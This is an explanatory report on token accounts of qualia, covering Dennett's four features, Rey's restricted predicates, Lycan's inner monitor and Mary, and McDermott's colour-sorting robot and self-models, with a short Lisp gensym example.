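# Qualia as opaque internal tokens: gensyms, robot self-models and reports of ineffable sensation

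## What a gensym is and what an account of qualia has to explain

Qualia (singular: quale) are the ways experiences seem to whoever has them, such as how red looks or how heat hurts. The way a glass of milk at sunset looks to the person holding it is one quale, and the way the milk tastes to her is another. Being phenomenally conscious means having experiences with qualia, which is different from being awake, paying attention or being able to report anything.

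Several philosophers and AI researchers have proposed that a sensation, so far as the system that has it can know it, is an internal token. The system can tell one token from another but cannot inspect what either consists of. Gary Drescher, an AI researcher, compared these tokens to gensyms, a kind of object in the programming language Lisp. The comparison is appealing because people can immediately tell the taste of milk from the taste of coffee but mostly cannot say what the difference is.

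The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia*, by Michael Tye, distinguishes four uses of the word. In the broadest, qualia are the qualities that make up what an experience is like for its subject, and Tye takes it for granted that they exist. In the narrowest, they are also nonphysical, impossible to describe and known without any possibility of error. A philosopher who says that qualia do not exist may be rejecting only the narrow sense, and can still agree that milk has a taste. This report uses the broad sense.

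### Dennett's four features

The best-known statement of what people believe about qualia comes from an opponent. Dennett (1988), in *Quining Qualia*, collected four features that the philosophical tradition ascribes to them: they are ineffable, intrinsic, private and directly apprehensible. (To "quine" something, in a joke dictionary that Dennett edited, is to deny resolutely that something real exists.)

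Ineffability is the apparent impossibility of saying in words what a sensation is like. However well the milk drinker describes the taste, her description seems not to convey it. Intrinsicness, the second feature, is part of the traditional explanation of the first. An intrinsic property belongs to a thing apart from its relations to anything else. The taste seems to be intrinsic and to have no parts, so there are no parts or relations to describe. Privacy is the apparent impossibility of anyone else's knowing or checking what one's sensation is like. Other people can watch what the drinker does and measure what her nerves do, but every such test seems to miss the taste itself. The same idea underlies the inverted spectrum, the supposed case of two people whose colour sensations are swapped though they speak and act alike. Finally, the drinker seems to be acquainted with the taste directly,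 without instruments or inference.

Dennett illustrates the appeal of these ideas by imagining a winery that replaces its human tasters with a machine. The machine has a funnel, chemical sensors and a printer. When someone pours in a sample, it prints a chemical assay and some remarks about a velvety Pinot that lacks stamina. It might beat the human tasters on every test of accuracy and consistency. Many people still feel sure that it would have nothing like what they enjoy when they taste wine. Dennett writes that anyone who feels this believes in qualia in the sense he means to demolish.

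Dennett mainly attacks the idea that people apprehend their qualia directly. In his example, two coffee tasters, Chase and Sanborn, loved their employer's coffee six years ago and now dislike it. Chase says the coffee tastes the same to him but his standards have risen. Sanborn says his standards haven't changed but the coffee now tastes different to him, because something has gone wrong in his taste buds or later in his perceptual processing. Each man is comparing today's taste with a remembered one, and if the memory has drifted, he can't tell from his experience. Blind tastings a few minutes apart, run by somebody else, would be better evidence about Chase than his own conviction. Dennett concludes that people have no special access to whether their qualia have changed.

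One can reply that Chase still knows how the coffee tastes to him right now. Dennett answers that there is little point in claiming this knowledge if nothing further follows from it. That answer is weaker than the argument before it, since a claim can be true without having further consequences. But the coffee tasters do show that people are confident of more than they can know about their own sensations. A theory of sensation therefore has to explain why the four features seem to hold, and it may succeed whether or not they do.

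Dennett offers the beginnings of such an explanation, in two parts. The first draws on an old spy trick, in which two agents each carry half of a torn Jello box and recognise each other by fitting the halves together. The torn edge is so intricate that nobody could write a description good enough to forge it from. The only practical way to specify its shape is to hold up the other half and say that it fits this. On Dennett's view, human senses detect similarly complicated properties, which are ineffable in practice because there is too much to say about them.

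The second strand is that people can recognise their own inner states without knowing how they do it. Dennett suggests that the physical difference between imagining a purple cow and imagining a green one might be a single one or zero in one of the brain's "registers" (in a computer, a register is a small storage cell). The problem here is the reverse of the first strand's, because whatever part of the person does the talking receives too little information to say anything about the state. The token accounts develop this second idea.

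Both strands have to allow for training, because practice can let people report detail in a sensation that was previously hidden from them. When someone plucks the low string of a guitar, the sound seems whole and indescribably guitar-like. If they pluck it again with a finger resting lightly at the octave, which isolates a high overtone, and then pluck the open string once more, many listeners can hear the overtone inside the note and say so. The complexity was there from the start, since listeners used it to recognise the sound as a guitar.

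### Explaining a report and explaining a sensation

Suppose the drinker puts down her glass and says, "I can't tell you what that tastes like." Explaining why she said it is a separate task from explaining why she experienced any taste at all, and doing the first does not obviously accomplish the second.

*The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (Chalmers, 2018) gives the standard distinction between the easy problems of consciousness and the hard problem. Speaking is a function, something the brain does, and finding a mechanism that performs a function is enough to explain it. Chalmers calls such problems easy in the sense that researchers know what a solution would look like, however long it takes to find one. The hard problem is to explain why all this functioning comes with experience, and it seems to remain open even after researchers have found every mechanism.

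Reports about experience are of two kinds. "I am feeling pain now" is an ordinary report, while "I can't see how consciousness could be physical" expresses a sense that experience poses a special problem. Chalmers's meta-problem is to explain why people say and think things of the second kind. He wants to explain the underlying dispositions to judge and to speak, more than the words themselves. A phenomenal judgement is a judgement about one's own experience, such as "this looks red" or "I cannot describe this", and a person can make one silently. His list of problem intuitions includes the thought that it is hard to know what other people's experiences are like, which is close to what Dennett calls privacy.

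Philosophers disagree about what explaining the reports of qualia would achieve. Illusionism is the view that qualia as usually described do not exist and that the task is to explain why we believe in them. For an illusionist, once the reports are explained, there are no further sensations left to explain. Chalmers holds that consciousness is real and that explaining our judgements about it does not solve the problem, though he expects the mechanisms behind those judgements to be closely connected to consciousness and so to constrain any theory of it. He names Drescher and the philosophers Georges Rey and Wolfgang Schwarz among possible illusionists, and all three have offered token accounts. A token account applies first to the reports, and extending it to the sensations requires a further argument.

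### Symbols, `eq` and `gensym`

Lisp is a family of programming languages that dates from the late 1950s. For decades it was the favourite language of symbolic AI, the approach that builds intelligence from explicit symbols and rules for manipulating them. A symbol in Lisp is an object, which here means a small record at some place in the computer's memory. According to Lisp Docs' *symbol System Class*, every symbol has a name and a property list (a place to attach further labelled facts), and it may also have a value, a function and a home package.

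A Lisp package is a catalogue of symbols, listed by name. When Lisp reads the word `milk` in a program, it looks up that name in the package and uses the symbol it finds. If there is none, Lisp creates one and adds it to the package, so the word `milk` leads to the same symbol every time. Programmers call a symbol filed in this way "interned".

The function `eq` returns true only if two references lead to "the same, identical object" (LispWorks, *Function EQ*, 1996). So `(eq 'milk 'milk)` is true, because both words lead to the same filed symbol. If a program builds two separate lists with the same contents, `eq` returns false for them, just as two copies of the same newspaper are separate objects.

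`gensym` creates a new symbol on each call and files it in no catalogue. The name is short for "generate symbol", as Common Lisp the Language's *Creating Symbols* explains, and programmers use the same word for the symbols that come out. Each has a printed name, usually the letter G and a number that goes up with every call. The printed name has no bearing on which symbol it is, and one can show this by forcing two gensyms to share a number:

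```lisp
(setq a (gensym 100))   ; a new symbol, which prints as #:G100
(setq b (gensym 100))   ; another new symbol, which also prints as #:G100
(eq a b)                ; false
```

Here `setq` stores a result under a variable, and the text after each semicolon is a comment for human readers. On the screen the two symbols look exactly alike. They are two objects all the same, and `eq` gives false for them and would give true for `(eq a a)`. The lines follow an example in LispWorks' *Function GENSYM* (1996), where a search of the catalogue for the name G100 also finds nothing. (Supplying the number by hand is an outdated practice, useful mainly for demonstrations like this one.)

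Programmers invented gensyms to prevent clashes between variable names. A macro is a piece of Lisp that writes other Lisp code before the program runs, and the code it writes often needs its own variable. Gigamonkeys' *Macros Defining Your Own*, a chapter of Peter Seibel's textbook *Practical Common Lisp*, builds a macro that runs through the prime numbers up to a limit and keeps the limit in a variable called `ending-value`. Suppose a programmer uses this macro to add up the primes from 0 to 10 and also calls her running total `ending-value`. She should get 17. Instead, every addition goes to the macro's variable and raises the limit from 10 to 12, then to 15, then to 20, and the loop never ends. If the macro calls `gensym` for a new variable name each time it writes out its code, the clash cannot happen, because nothing the programmer types can refer to that symbol.

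The comparison with sensations relies on an idealised gensym. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Gary Drescher, July 18, 2016* (2016) quotes Drescher as saying that a gensym has "no parts or properties, as far as the Lisp program can discern", apart from its unique identity. This is true for a program that can examine symbols only with `eq`, but not for ordinary Lisp programs. A real gensym has a print name, which any program can read letter by letter, and a property list, which starts empty but can hold whatever a programmer attaches.

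A program that can only compare gensyms using `eq` cannot detect which gensym plays which part. Let *f* be any rule that exchanges the gensyms one for one everywhere they occur, including in the program's memory. For any two gensyms *a* and *b*, `eq` gives the same answer for *f*(*a*) and *f*(*b*) as it gave for *a* and *b*. The program's behaviour depends on the gensyms only through those answers, so it behaves exactly as before. It can still sort gensyms into groups, count the groups and recognise a gensym it has met before. However, `eq` does not measure degrees of similarity. People judge orange to be closer to red than to blue, and same-or-different answers about three distinct tokens cannot yield that judgement, so a token account of colour has to give the program information beyond those answers.

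### The reporter and the barrier

An opaque token is an internal item that a system can compare with others but whose makeup it cannot inspect. One part of a system may be able to inspect what another part cannot, so "opaque" here means opaque to the reporter, the part that forms and states judgements about the system's own states. The barrier between the reporter and the rest of the system may simply be that certain information has no route to the reporter.

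In its original form, Dennett's wine-tasting machine prints its full assay, so its reporter has all the figures and the taste of a Pinot is not ineffable to it. Suppose engineers split the machine in two. One half keeps the sensors and performs the assay. The other half, the reporter, writes the commentary and receives only a single token for each sample, the same token whenever the assay comes out the same. The reporter can still state that the second glass matches the first and that the third is new. But it has no information about what the Pinot's taste consists in, even though the sensing is as rich as before and the figures are stored in the same cabinet, where an engineer could read them.

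It is less clear what the divided machine would print. It might print nothing, or accurately print that it has no data on the composition of the sample. Or it might print that the taste is simple and that no words could convey it, which is what people tend to say. Opacity by itself guarantees only that a description is missing, not that the machine will claim none is possible. A program that fails to find a file, for example, returns an error message without claiming that the file is indescribable. To make that claim, the reporter probably needs something more, perhaps a self-model (a system's representation of itself, used to predict and explain its own behaviour) or rules for drawing conclusions from a failed attempt to look inside. And if a programmer simply types in the sentence "my sensations are ineffable" for the machine to print, the output is no evidence about opacity. So for any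 machine of this kind, built or imagined, one has to ask what its reporter can detect, what is hidden from it, and what it would report based only on what it can detect.

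## Sensations as special words in a language of thought: Rey and Lycan

Philosophers who think of the mind as a kind of computer could treat an internal token as a symbol in a language of thought. According to the language-of-thought hypothesis, which Jerry Fodor gave its modern form in 1975, thinking is computation over sentence-like symbols in the head. The symbols need not be English, and babies and animals may use them too. Like sentences, they have parts, including predicates (the part of a sentence that attributes something to a thing, such as "is ripe"). The brain operates on them by their form alone, as a calculator does with numerals. Suppose someone's head contains inner sentences meaning "that tomato is ripe" and "ripe tomatoes are sweet". A mechanism that matches the repeated part can produce a new sentence meaning "that tomato is sweet" without understanding any of them.

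### Predicates reserved for the senses

Rey (1991), in "Sensations in a language of thought", applied the language of thought hypothesis to sensations, and returned to the idea in "Sensational Sentences Switched" (1992) and "Sensational Sentences" (1993). He proposed that to have a sensation is to process inner sentences containing restricted predicates, which only the sensory systems can trigger, not reasoning or hearsay.

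Suppose a woman looks at a tomato. Several kinds of cell in her eyes respond in different proportions, and her visual system compares the responses. It then produces an inner sentence, R(a), where *a* stands for the tomato and R is a predicate restricted to this kind of visual response. The rest of her mind receives the sentence but not the cell responses or the comparisons. It can match today's R with one stored yesterday. It can also move from R(a) to the ordinary inner sentence RED(a), which means that the tomato is red, and to the judgement "this looks red to me", which she can say aloud.

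If the greengrocer had told her the colour, she could have reached RED(a) without looking, but not R(a). This explains why knowing there is a red tomato in a closed fridge doesn't make anything look red, and why thinking about a burn doesn't hurt. Imagination is a harder case, because people can call up something like the look of red with their eyes shut. Rey's proposal can allow for this if the visual system takes part in imagining.

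Treating sensations as sentences also removes an old difficulty for materialists. William Lycan's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Representational Theories of Consciousness* (2000), illustrates it with Bertie, who sees a green after-image when a red flash bulb goes off. Nothing in the room or in Bertie's brain is green, so the green thing seems to be nonphysical. But a sentence can describe a green blob that doesn't exist, without itself being green. Lycan says that Bertie's visual system represents such a blob. He describes Rey as favouring a more radical view that eliminates sensory qualities such as the greenness of the after-image. On such a view, the inner predicate is real, but nothing has the quality it seems to pick out.

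A restricted predicate does not obviously differ from any other input code. In a burglar alarm, only the window contacts can trigger the broken-window signal, and nobody thinks the alarm has sensations. Merely representing a colour is even easier. As Lycan points out, one can say "red" aloud or send it in Morse code without anything looking red as a result.

The alarm lacks the rest of the language. Its signal sets off a siren, whereas R can combine with other predicates, enter memory and serve as a premise. Even this may not be enough for a sensation. Dennett (1994), in *Get Real*, discusses Cyc, an AI project that consists of millions of hand-coded propositions and an inference engine for reasoning with them. If engineers connected a camera to Cyc and reserved one predicate for the camera's use, that predicate would be restricted and would combine freely with the others, but few people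 would conclude that Cyc had a sensation of red. Rey could reasonably reply that human sensory predicates do far more, such as guiding attention and making people pull away from a flame. But then the predicate's role in the whole system would explain much more about sensation than the restriction on its source does.

### Dennett's reply to Rey

Brains also process sensory information that people don't notice. Patients with blindsight, a condition caused by brain damage, can respond to objects in a part of their visual field where they say they see nothing. If their visual systems still produce restricted predicates, Rey has to say which inner sentences containing those predicates are conscious. In "Dennett's Unrealistic Psychology" (1994) he sketched a theory in which the brain holds inner sentences in different registers. Dennett, replying in the same journal issue, calls these c-registers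 and u-registers, for conscious and unconscious contents.

Rey and Dennett disagree about whether there is always a fact about which contents are conscious. Suppose an experimenter flashes a disc and then a ring that closely surrounds where the disc was. People often report only the ring. The brain may have removed the disc before it reached consciousness, or the person may have consciously seen the disc and forgotten it at once. Dennett calls the first account Stalinesque, after staged trials, and the second Orwellian, after the rewriting of history. People would say the same thing in either case, so he concludes that there is no fact about which account is right. Rey admitted that he didn't know which account his theory would favour, but saw no reason to conclude that there was no answer. If c-registers exist, a neuroscientist could in principle check whether a sentence about the disc was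 ever in one.

Dennett accepts that if Rey could justify sorting the registers in this way, inspection would settle the matter, but he doubts that anyone can. He argues that the tasks a c-register would perform are spread over many brain structures that work at different times, so labelling one group of them "conscious" would be arbitrary. It might also have bizarre results, such as the conclusion that left-handed people aren't conscious.

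Dennett compares the search for c-registers to a story about imaginary people who believe in "fatigues". They hold that too many fatigues spoil your aim, and they ask visiting scientists where fatigues go during sleep. The scientists already know enough about tiredness to see that nothing in the body corresponds to the word. Dennett calls it "hysterical realism" to insist that something must correspond to it, and he accepts Rey's label for his own position, "superficialism".

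Much depends on whether "conscious" is a word like "water", which turned out to name a substance with a hidden nature, or whether it is meant to name something with a hidden nature but fails. Dennett thinks neuroscience has already shown that it fails. In support he cites Einstein, who made progress by treating gravity and acceleration as equivalent because no local observation could tell them apart. However, physicists accepted that equivalence because of the theory built on it, and the claim that the two stories about the disc are equivalent would need the same kind of support.

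A theory of the reports does not need c-registers. It only has to specify which sentences reach the reporter, whether or not they count as conscious when they get there. But it is then open to another complaint that Dennett mentions. He and Rey both dismiss zombies, imaginary beings that act just like conscious people but have no experience. Dennett still admits that believers in qualia could say, with some justice, that Rey has changed the subject by redefining the problem out of existence.

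### Lycan's inner monitor

Lycan also explains sensations by representation. Cavanna and Nani (2014), in *William Lycan*, quote his general thesis from *Consciousness and Experience* (1996) that representation and the functional organisation of the mind's components account for all of the mind's special properties. His special inner words come in at a later stage than Rey's. When Bertie sees the after-image, a perceptual state represents something green. An inner monitor, a mechanism that scans Bertie's own mental states, then represents that perceptual state and files it under an inner word. This word is semantically primitive (it has no definition and isn't built out of other words), and it has no synonym in any public language.

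Lycan uses the monitor to distinguish conscious sensations from unconscious ones. A colour can register in Bertie's vision without his noticing it, and Lycan holds that there is then nothing it is like for Bertie to experience it. Dennett's doubt applies here too, since monitoring may be scattered around the brain. Charles Siewert objects in *Consciousness Neglect and Inner Sense* (2001) that Lycan's theory relies on a nonconceptual representation of one's own states, which Lycan hasn't explained well enough to show that people have it. Calling the representation a word doesn't help much, because words normally express concepts.

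Lycan illustrates ineffability with a short conversation. Ludwig asks Bertie what colour his after-image looks, and Bertie says green. Ludwig then asks what it is like to experience that green look, and Bertie points to a coat of the same colour. When Ludwig asks for an answer without a comparison, Bertie has nothing to say. "Green" describes the colour that the experience presents, but Bertie can't describe what experiencing it is like. On the inner-word account, he has a word for the experience but can't explain it to Ludwig, because it has no public equivalent and no definition. The account also implies a kind of privacy. Ludwig's monitor scans only Ludwig's states, so he cannot apply Bertie's inner word to Bertie's sensation, much as only Bertie can refer to Bertie by saying "I".

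The lack of a synonym doesn't fully explain why sensations are ineffable. A word with no one-word equivalent in another language can still be easy to translate with a phrase. Translation fails only if the word is also primitive, so that no phrase spells out its meaning. But primitive words may be very common. Fodor held that most everyday words, including "dog", express primitive concepts, yet people can say a great deal about dogs because the concept is connected to barking, fur, walks and much else. An inner word for a sensation has few such connections, and most of them are comparisons like the one Bertie made with the coat.

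The word also differs in how a listener can acquire it. Someone who has never met a dog can learn a lot about dogs from a description. On Lycan's account, a listener gets an inner word for a sensation only when his own monitor responds to that sensation in him, and talking doesn't produce the sensation. So translation fails because the word has few connections and because of how it is triggered. This explanation is close to Rey's restriction. Saying that the word has no synonym mostly restates the failure. As with the divided wine-tasting machine, the lack of a description doesn't explain why Bertie would claim that none is possible.

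Like gensyms compared with `eq`, primitive words also leave out similarity structure, or how alike different sensations are. Lycan could reply that the similarities belong to the colours that the perceptual state represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Adam Pautz's objection that blue looks more like purple than like green, yet blue surfaces reflect light more as green surfaces do. The similarities people experience seem to follow the nervous system more closely than the surfaces. Lycan answers that vision may misrepresent how alike the colours are.

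### What Mary learns

The philosopher Frank Jackson published a famous argument in 1982 against physicalism, the view that the world is entirely physical. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts it, a scientist called Mary has to study the world from a black-and-white room through a black-and-white monitor. She specialises in the neurophysiology of vision and acquires all the physical information there is about what happens when people see ripe tomatoes or the sky. When she leaves the room and sees a red tomato, she seems to learn what it is like to see red.

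The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* separates two claims in the argument. The first is that some truths about consciousness cannot be deduced from the complete physical truth. The second, which Jackson infers from the first, is that the complete physical truth is not the whole truth about the world.

Lycan accepts that Mary gains information, as the title of Lycan (1995), *A limited defense of phenomenal information*, suggests, but he rejects the inference. In her room, Mary knows all about the brain state of someone looking at a tomato, which her neuroscience textbooks call N. When she goes outside, she enters that state for the first time, and her monitor represents it with a new inner word, M. Both words refer to the same state, but M is primitive, so no definition connects it with anything in her textbooks, and she could not have deduced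 in advance that N is M. Similarly, someone can know that a lake contains water without knowing that it contains H2O. Mary has learned an old fact in a new vocabulary, and she cannot pass it on to a colleague who is still in the room.

Knowing about a word is different from being able to use it. Mary's physical knowledge would let her predict everything her monitor was going to do, so in her room she can describe the new word, M, as fully as she likes. But she cannot use M, because her monitor has never supplied it. Similarly, a programmer who knows a gensym's printed name cannot get hold of the gensym by typing that name.

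One objection is that a new name is too small a gain, since Mary would learn nothing about vision if a colleague renamed N "Fred". Lycan can answer that M, unlike "Fred", comes with new abilities, such as recognising red by sight and remembering how it looked. The comparison with water is incomplete, though. We associate "water" with properties such as being clear and drinkable, and "H2O" with a chemical composition, which helps explain why it was a discovery that they name the same stuff. If Mary likewise associated M with a further property of N, Jackson could ask whether that property is physical. So Lycan has to say that M refers to N directly, and that acquiring such a word is enough to make Mary feel she has discovered something. If that is possible, Jackson's inference fails, because Mary's inability to deduce the truth has a physical explanation, but it doesn't follow that M is all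 she gained.

In *There Are No Phenomenal Concepts*, Ball (2009) argues against the common assumption that some concepts are available only to people who have had a certain experience. He draws on the reasoning behind externalism, the view that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings, which may include other speakers. By that reasoning, Mary might share her colleagues' concept of what red looks like before she leaves the room, just by talking with them. If so, her discovery on leaving could not consist in acquiring that concept. Lycan can't easily dismiss this argument, since he is also an externalist about sensory qualities. He could reply that two inner words with the same meaning are still different words if different things trigger them. His answer to Jackson would then depend much more on the mechanism that gives Mary her new word than on what the word means.

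A machine could contain the same mechanism. Suppose it has a complete diagram of its own circuits, a camera that has so far sent only shades of grey, and a monitor of the kind Lycan describes. When the camera first sends a signal for red, the machine gains a token it could not have obtained from the diagram. If it also has rules for reporting what it could and could not have worked out beforehand, it will report that it has learned something by seeing red. Lycan's explanation covers that report whether or not the machine experiences red.

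## McDermott's robot that sorts colours

In *A Computational Theory of Consciousness*, the third chapter of his book *Mind and Mechanism* (2001), the Yale computer scientist Drew McDermott asks what a robot would come to believe about its own perceptions. Rey and Lycan, by contrast, started from human minds and asked what kind of inner symbol a sensation could be. McDermott argues that any intelligent robot would have to exhibit something very much like consciousness, and then that human consciousness is exactly the same thing. His robots are imaginary, and he admits that they go far beyond what anyone could build at the time.

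### The stick that looks bent

In McDermott's example, a robot pushes a straight stick into a pool of water, and its vision system reports that the stick has bent. The robot then feels the stick and finds it straight. The simplest robot would write "stick bent" and then "stick straight", which is also what it would write if the stick really had bent and straightened again. A better one corrects itself and writes that the stick never bent. If it remembers its earlier reports, it can add that it first concluded "bent" and later rejected that conclusion. It still can't say that the stick *looked* bent, because it would have to perceive the output of its vision system as well as use it to learn about the stick.

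The rest of the robot can use the vision module's output in two ways. Under what McDermott calls normal access, it treats the output as information about the world, for example that there is a bent stick in the pool. Under introspective access, it treats the output as information about the module, in this case that the vision system is producing the result "bent stick". A robot with both kinds of access can report that the stick looks bent but is straight. It can also learn from the mistake, so the next time it sees a stick enter water, it predicts that the stick will turn out to be straight.

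People benefit from introspective access in the same way. Someone who buys a new alarm clock may wake up thinking the phone is ringing. If she remembers that the clock sounded like the phone, she can start to notice how the two sounds differ. Archer fish probably have no such access. They spit droplets at insects to knock them into the water, so they constantly look through the surface that makes the stick look bent. McDermott presumes that evolution has built the correction into their visual systems, which would mean the fish never get the distorted version.

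McDermott chose the word "cognizant" to describe having access to a representation without implying any experience. He applies it to the robot as a whole, meaning whatever people are talking to when they talk to the robot, which is in effect the reporter. He calls this a slightly dubious trick, because it seems to make animals and infants unconscious. Later in the chapter he loosens the definition so that a system is cognizant of something if its self-model can access a representation of it, whether or not the system can talk.

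### Where introspection stops

A person's two eyes receive slightly different images. The brain matches small pieces of the left image with pieces of the right, measures how far each piece has shifted, and works out depth from the shifts. A person who looks at two flat pictures through a stereoscope sees depth that she knows isn't there. She is cognizant of the depth but not of the matching or the shifts, even if she has read about them.

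McDermott points out that a designer could change which information the robot has access to. If it had access to the shifts as well as the depth, it could look into the stereoscope, register the shifts and not infer any depth from them. A robot with access only to the depth, like a human, would see depth but decide that the object was flat. The designer could also withhold the depth, so that the robot was aware only of the conclusion that it was looking at a flat object made up of two similar pictures. McDermott thinks this last robot might be easier to build than one resembling us.

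Practice can also change what people notice about their own perception. Artists learn to notice how large things appear in the visual field, as distinct from how large they are. Anyone can see the difference by looking at two people of similar height, one near and one far away, and imagining horizontal lines touching the top and bottom of the near person. The far person fits between the lines with room to spare. McDermott imagines a species with eyesight as good as ours that couldn't do this, because its members could imagine lines only as lying in three-dimensional space.

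If access depends on design in this way, the fact that a sensation seems simple is poor evidence that it is. The same visual process could seem to have many parts or none, depending on which stages the reporter could access. This counts against the traditional view that a taste seems to have no parts because it has none.

### A robot that reports only likeness

In McDermott's main example, a robot sees colours through three filters, which respond to the same ranges of light as the three pigments in human eyes. It can tell apart the same colours that people can, and its judgements of how similar they are fall within the human range. A comparator, which measures how alike two inputs are, checks each colour in view against a set of stored colours. The reporter receives only the comparator's judgements of identity and similarity. It has no access to the filters, just as people can't discover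 by introspection that they have three pigments.

A very simple comparator could treat the three filter readings as coordinates and measure the distance between two colours. In an invented example, the robot has stored readings of (1, 5, 2) for a leaf and (1, 2, 7) for a patch of sky. A house in picture A gives (1, 2, 6), and a house in picture B gives (2, 5, 2). House A is 5 units from the leaf and 1 from the sky. House B is 1 unit from the leaf and about 6 from the sky. The reporter receives only these distances, not the readings. If an engineer swapped the first and third readings everywhere in the robot, including its memory, every distance would stay the same, and so would everything the robot said about colour.

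The comparator supplies the similarity structure that is missing when gensyms are compared only with `eq`. The robot could calculate from enough similarity judgements that its colours fill a three-dimensional space, and guess that it had three kinds of sensor. Psychologists apply the same technique, called multidimensional scaling, to people's judgements. But the robot would be reasoning about itself from evidence, as an outside scientist would, and it still couldn't find the filter readings by introspection.

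The robot can learn colour words because they largely follow similarity. "Green" covers everything whose colour looks similar to that of tree leaves, with plenty of borderline cases. McDermott then has philosophers show the robot the two pictures. It reports that picture A contains nothing green and that picture B contains a green house. When they ask how it knows, it points at the house and says, "Look!" They explain that they are asking why it takes what it sees as evidence, and the robot doesn't know. When they ask how this house differs from the one in picture A, it can say only that house B "looks like" other green things and house A "looks like" other blue things.

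As far as the robot can report, all green things share a property that it can't analyse. According to McDermott, it "could not possibly say anything else", because judgements of similarity are the only link between its colour system and its language system. The shared property plays the same part in the robot as the quale of green does in a human mind.

The philosophers were asking for a reason, but the robot has only a cause. An expert who judges that a Rembrandt is a fake can give her reason by listing the aspects of the painting that persuaded her. When someone hears that one note is higher than another, the cause is that the two sounds produce different signals in the ear and the brain compares them. She isn't aware of the signals, so she can't cite them. She may insist that her reason is that the notes *sound* different, but this only repeats her judgement. McDermott thinks that people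 often confuse asking for a reason with asking for a cause. Someone who finds no reason for a judgement can easily suppose that it rests on a special quality that she perceives directly.

The distinction explains quite well why the questioning stops where it does. It is less clear whether the robot has to describe the stopping point as a *quality*. A robot with introspective access could use the same information to say "my vision system rates this house as very similar to leaves", which mentions no indescribable property.

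### How it tells 1 from 0

McDermott doesn't expect every robot to have a comparator of this kind. A builder could let the reporter read the three filter outputs directly, or even a full mathematical breakdown of the light. He argues that more access would only move the point where the robot's explanations stop. If the robot represented numbers in binary, it might experience colours as strings of ones and zeros, but then it couldn't say how it tells a 1 from a 0. The 1 would seem ineffably "one-ish" to it, and the 0 would seem to have pure "zero-ness".

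The claim that reasons run out is sound. To give a reason for judging two things different, the robot has to cite a difference between them that it can detect. It can then be asked for a reason for that second judgement. A finite robot can cite only finitely many judgements, so it eventually reaches one for which it has no reason, unless it argues in a circle. Extra instruments don't change this. Stenberg (2005) explains in *Virtual Reality and McDermott's Model of the Mind* that a 0 in a digital computer corresponds to one range of voltages and a 1 to another. Engineers could install a voltmeter and give the reporter its readings, but the reporter would receive them as more ones and zeros.

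However, how much the robot can't describe depends greatly on where its explanation stops. If each of its three filters produces an eight-digit binary number, the resulting 24 digits can specify any of about 16.8 million colours. The robot could read out the digits for the green house, and another robot of the same design could reproduce the colour exactly. Neither could explain the difference between 1 and 0, but that difference would be the same for red, green and every other colour. It would be strange to call colours ineffable for these robots, just as it would be strange to call a recipe ineffable because the cook who wrote it down can't explain how she recognises the letter *e*.

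People can also be unable to give a reason for a judgement without reporting any mysterious quality. An English speaker knows at once that "cat" is an English word and "blick" isn't. Asked how she knows, she will probably say that she just does, and she is unlikely to add that "cat" has some indescribable quality of being a word. Similarly, when the robot reaches its last judgement, it could say that 1 and 0 are different and that it knows nothing more about it. McDermott therefore needs another premise to get from a missing reason to an ineffable "one-ish" experience.

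He comes close to supplying one when he discusses a painting by the American artist Bob Thompson, whose human figures are filled in with flat colours. Suppose two of the figures are yellow and two are red. If asked how it knows this, the robot can say only that the first two are filled with something that looks one way and the others with something that looks different. Its vision system gives it both shapes and judgements of similarity. It attaches the judgements to the shapes, and so comes to believe that each patch is uniformly filled with whatever makes it similar to other patches. This partly explains why people think of green as a stuff spread over a surface, but don't think that way about the fact that "cat" is a word. The explanation applies less easily to smells, which are at least as hard to describe as colours but fill no definite shape.

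### Stuck in the self-model

McDermott traces the robot's belief in qualities to its self-model, and he wants the idea of a self-model to sound ordinary. For example, a computer that keeps an inventory of office equipment has a simple self-model if it lists itself and predicts when the office will replace it.

McDermott uses a robot standing beside a bomb with a lit fuse to show how self-models can lead to peculiar beliefs. The robot's model predicts that the bomb will explode. Whether the robot will be destroyed depends on whether it rolls away, which depends on what its model predicts. To calculate its own decision in advance, the model would have to contain a complete copy of itself, and that copy would have to contain another. So the robot has to treat its next action as still open. It can conclude only that it will be destroyed if it stays and will survive if it leaves, and this conclusion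 causes it to leave. McDermott infers that such a system will always believe that its decisions are undetermined, even though they have causes like everything else.

McDermott then says that when a robot introspects, it is "stuck" in its self-model. It can't stop believing that its actions are exempt from causal laws, that some things are bad in themselves (such as extreme heat, for a robot in a burning building), or that objects look alike because of their intrinsic sensory qualities. He allows that a robot might fully understand that it believes it is free only because its self-model contains that belief, but it would still believe it.

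The belief about sensory qualities has much weaker support than the belief about decisions. A robot can't predict all its own decisions, because the attempt leads to an endless series of models inside models. It could still have an accurate model of its own colour vision, since it could represent its three filters and its comparator as easily as it represents the parts of another robot. So if its self-model describes colours as intrinsic qualities, evolution or an engineer must have made it that way. McDermott says that a self-model's beliefs are generally useful and close enough to the truth, but he doesn't show why a belief in intrinsic qualities would be more useful than a belief in similarity ratings.

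"Stuck" can also have a weaker sense, in which the robot can't escape the appearance but can give up the belief. A stick in water still looks bent to someone who understands refraction, because the knowledge doesn't alter what the vision system produces, but that person doesn't believe the stick is bent. Similarly, learning about filters and comparators presumably wouldn't change how green things looked to the robot, but the robot could report that they seem to share an intrinsic quality and probably don't. Dennett holds roughly this view of his own sensations. If he is sincere, people can give up the belief in qualia as a considered opinion and are stuck only with the appearance. An account of why people find their sensations ineffable probably needs only the appearance.

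### From virtual consciousness to the real thing

McDermott says that a system has virtual consciousness if it relies on a certain kind of self-model. The model must attribute qualia to the system's perceptions and emotions, treat some outcomes as good or bad in themselves, and represent the system's choices as uncaused. He expects scientists will eventually be able to establish from the outside whether a machine or an animal has it. He then claims that virtual consciousness is the same thing as real phenomenal consciousness. On this view, a sensation is a perceptual event as the self-model represents it. A thermostat has no sensations of heat. If it modelled itself as having sensations, it would be conscious, but not of any temperature reading that failed to reach the self-model.

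McDermott's account goes beyond Lycan's theory of an inner monitor. In a passage McDermott quotes, Lycan says that monitoring a mental state can't give it a quale and only makes the person aware of one that was already there. McDermott replies that there is no place or need for qualia in an ordinary computational system, and that self-modelling alone creates them.

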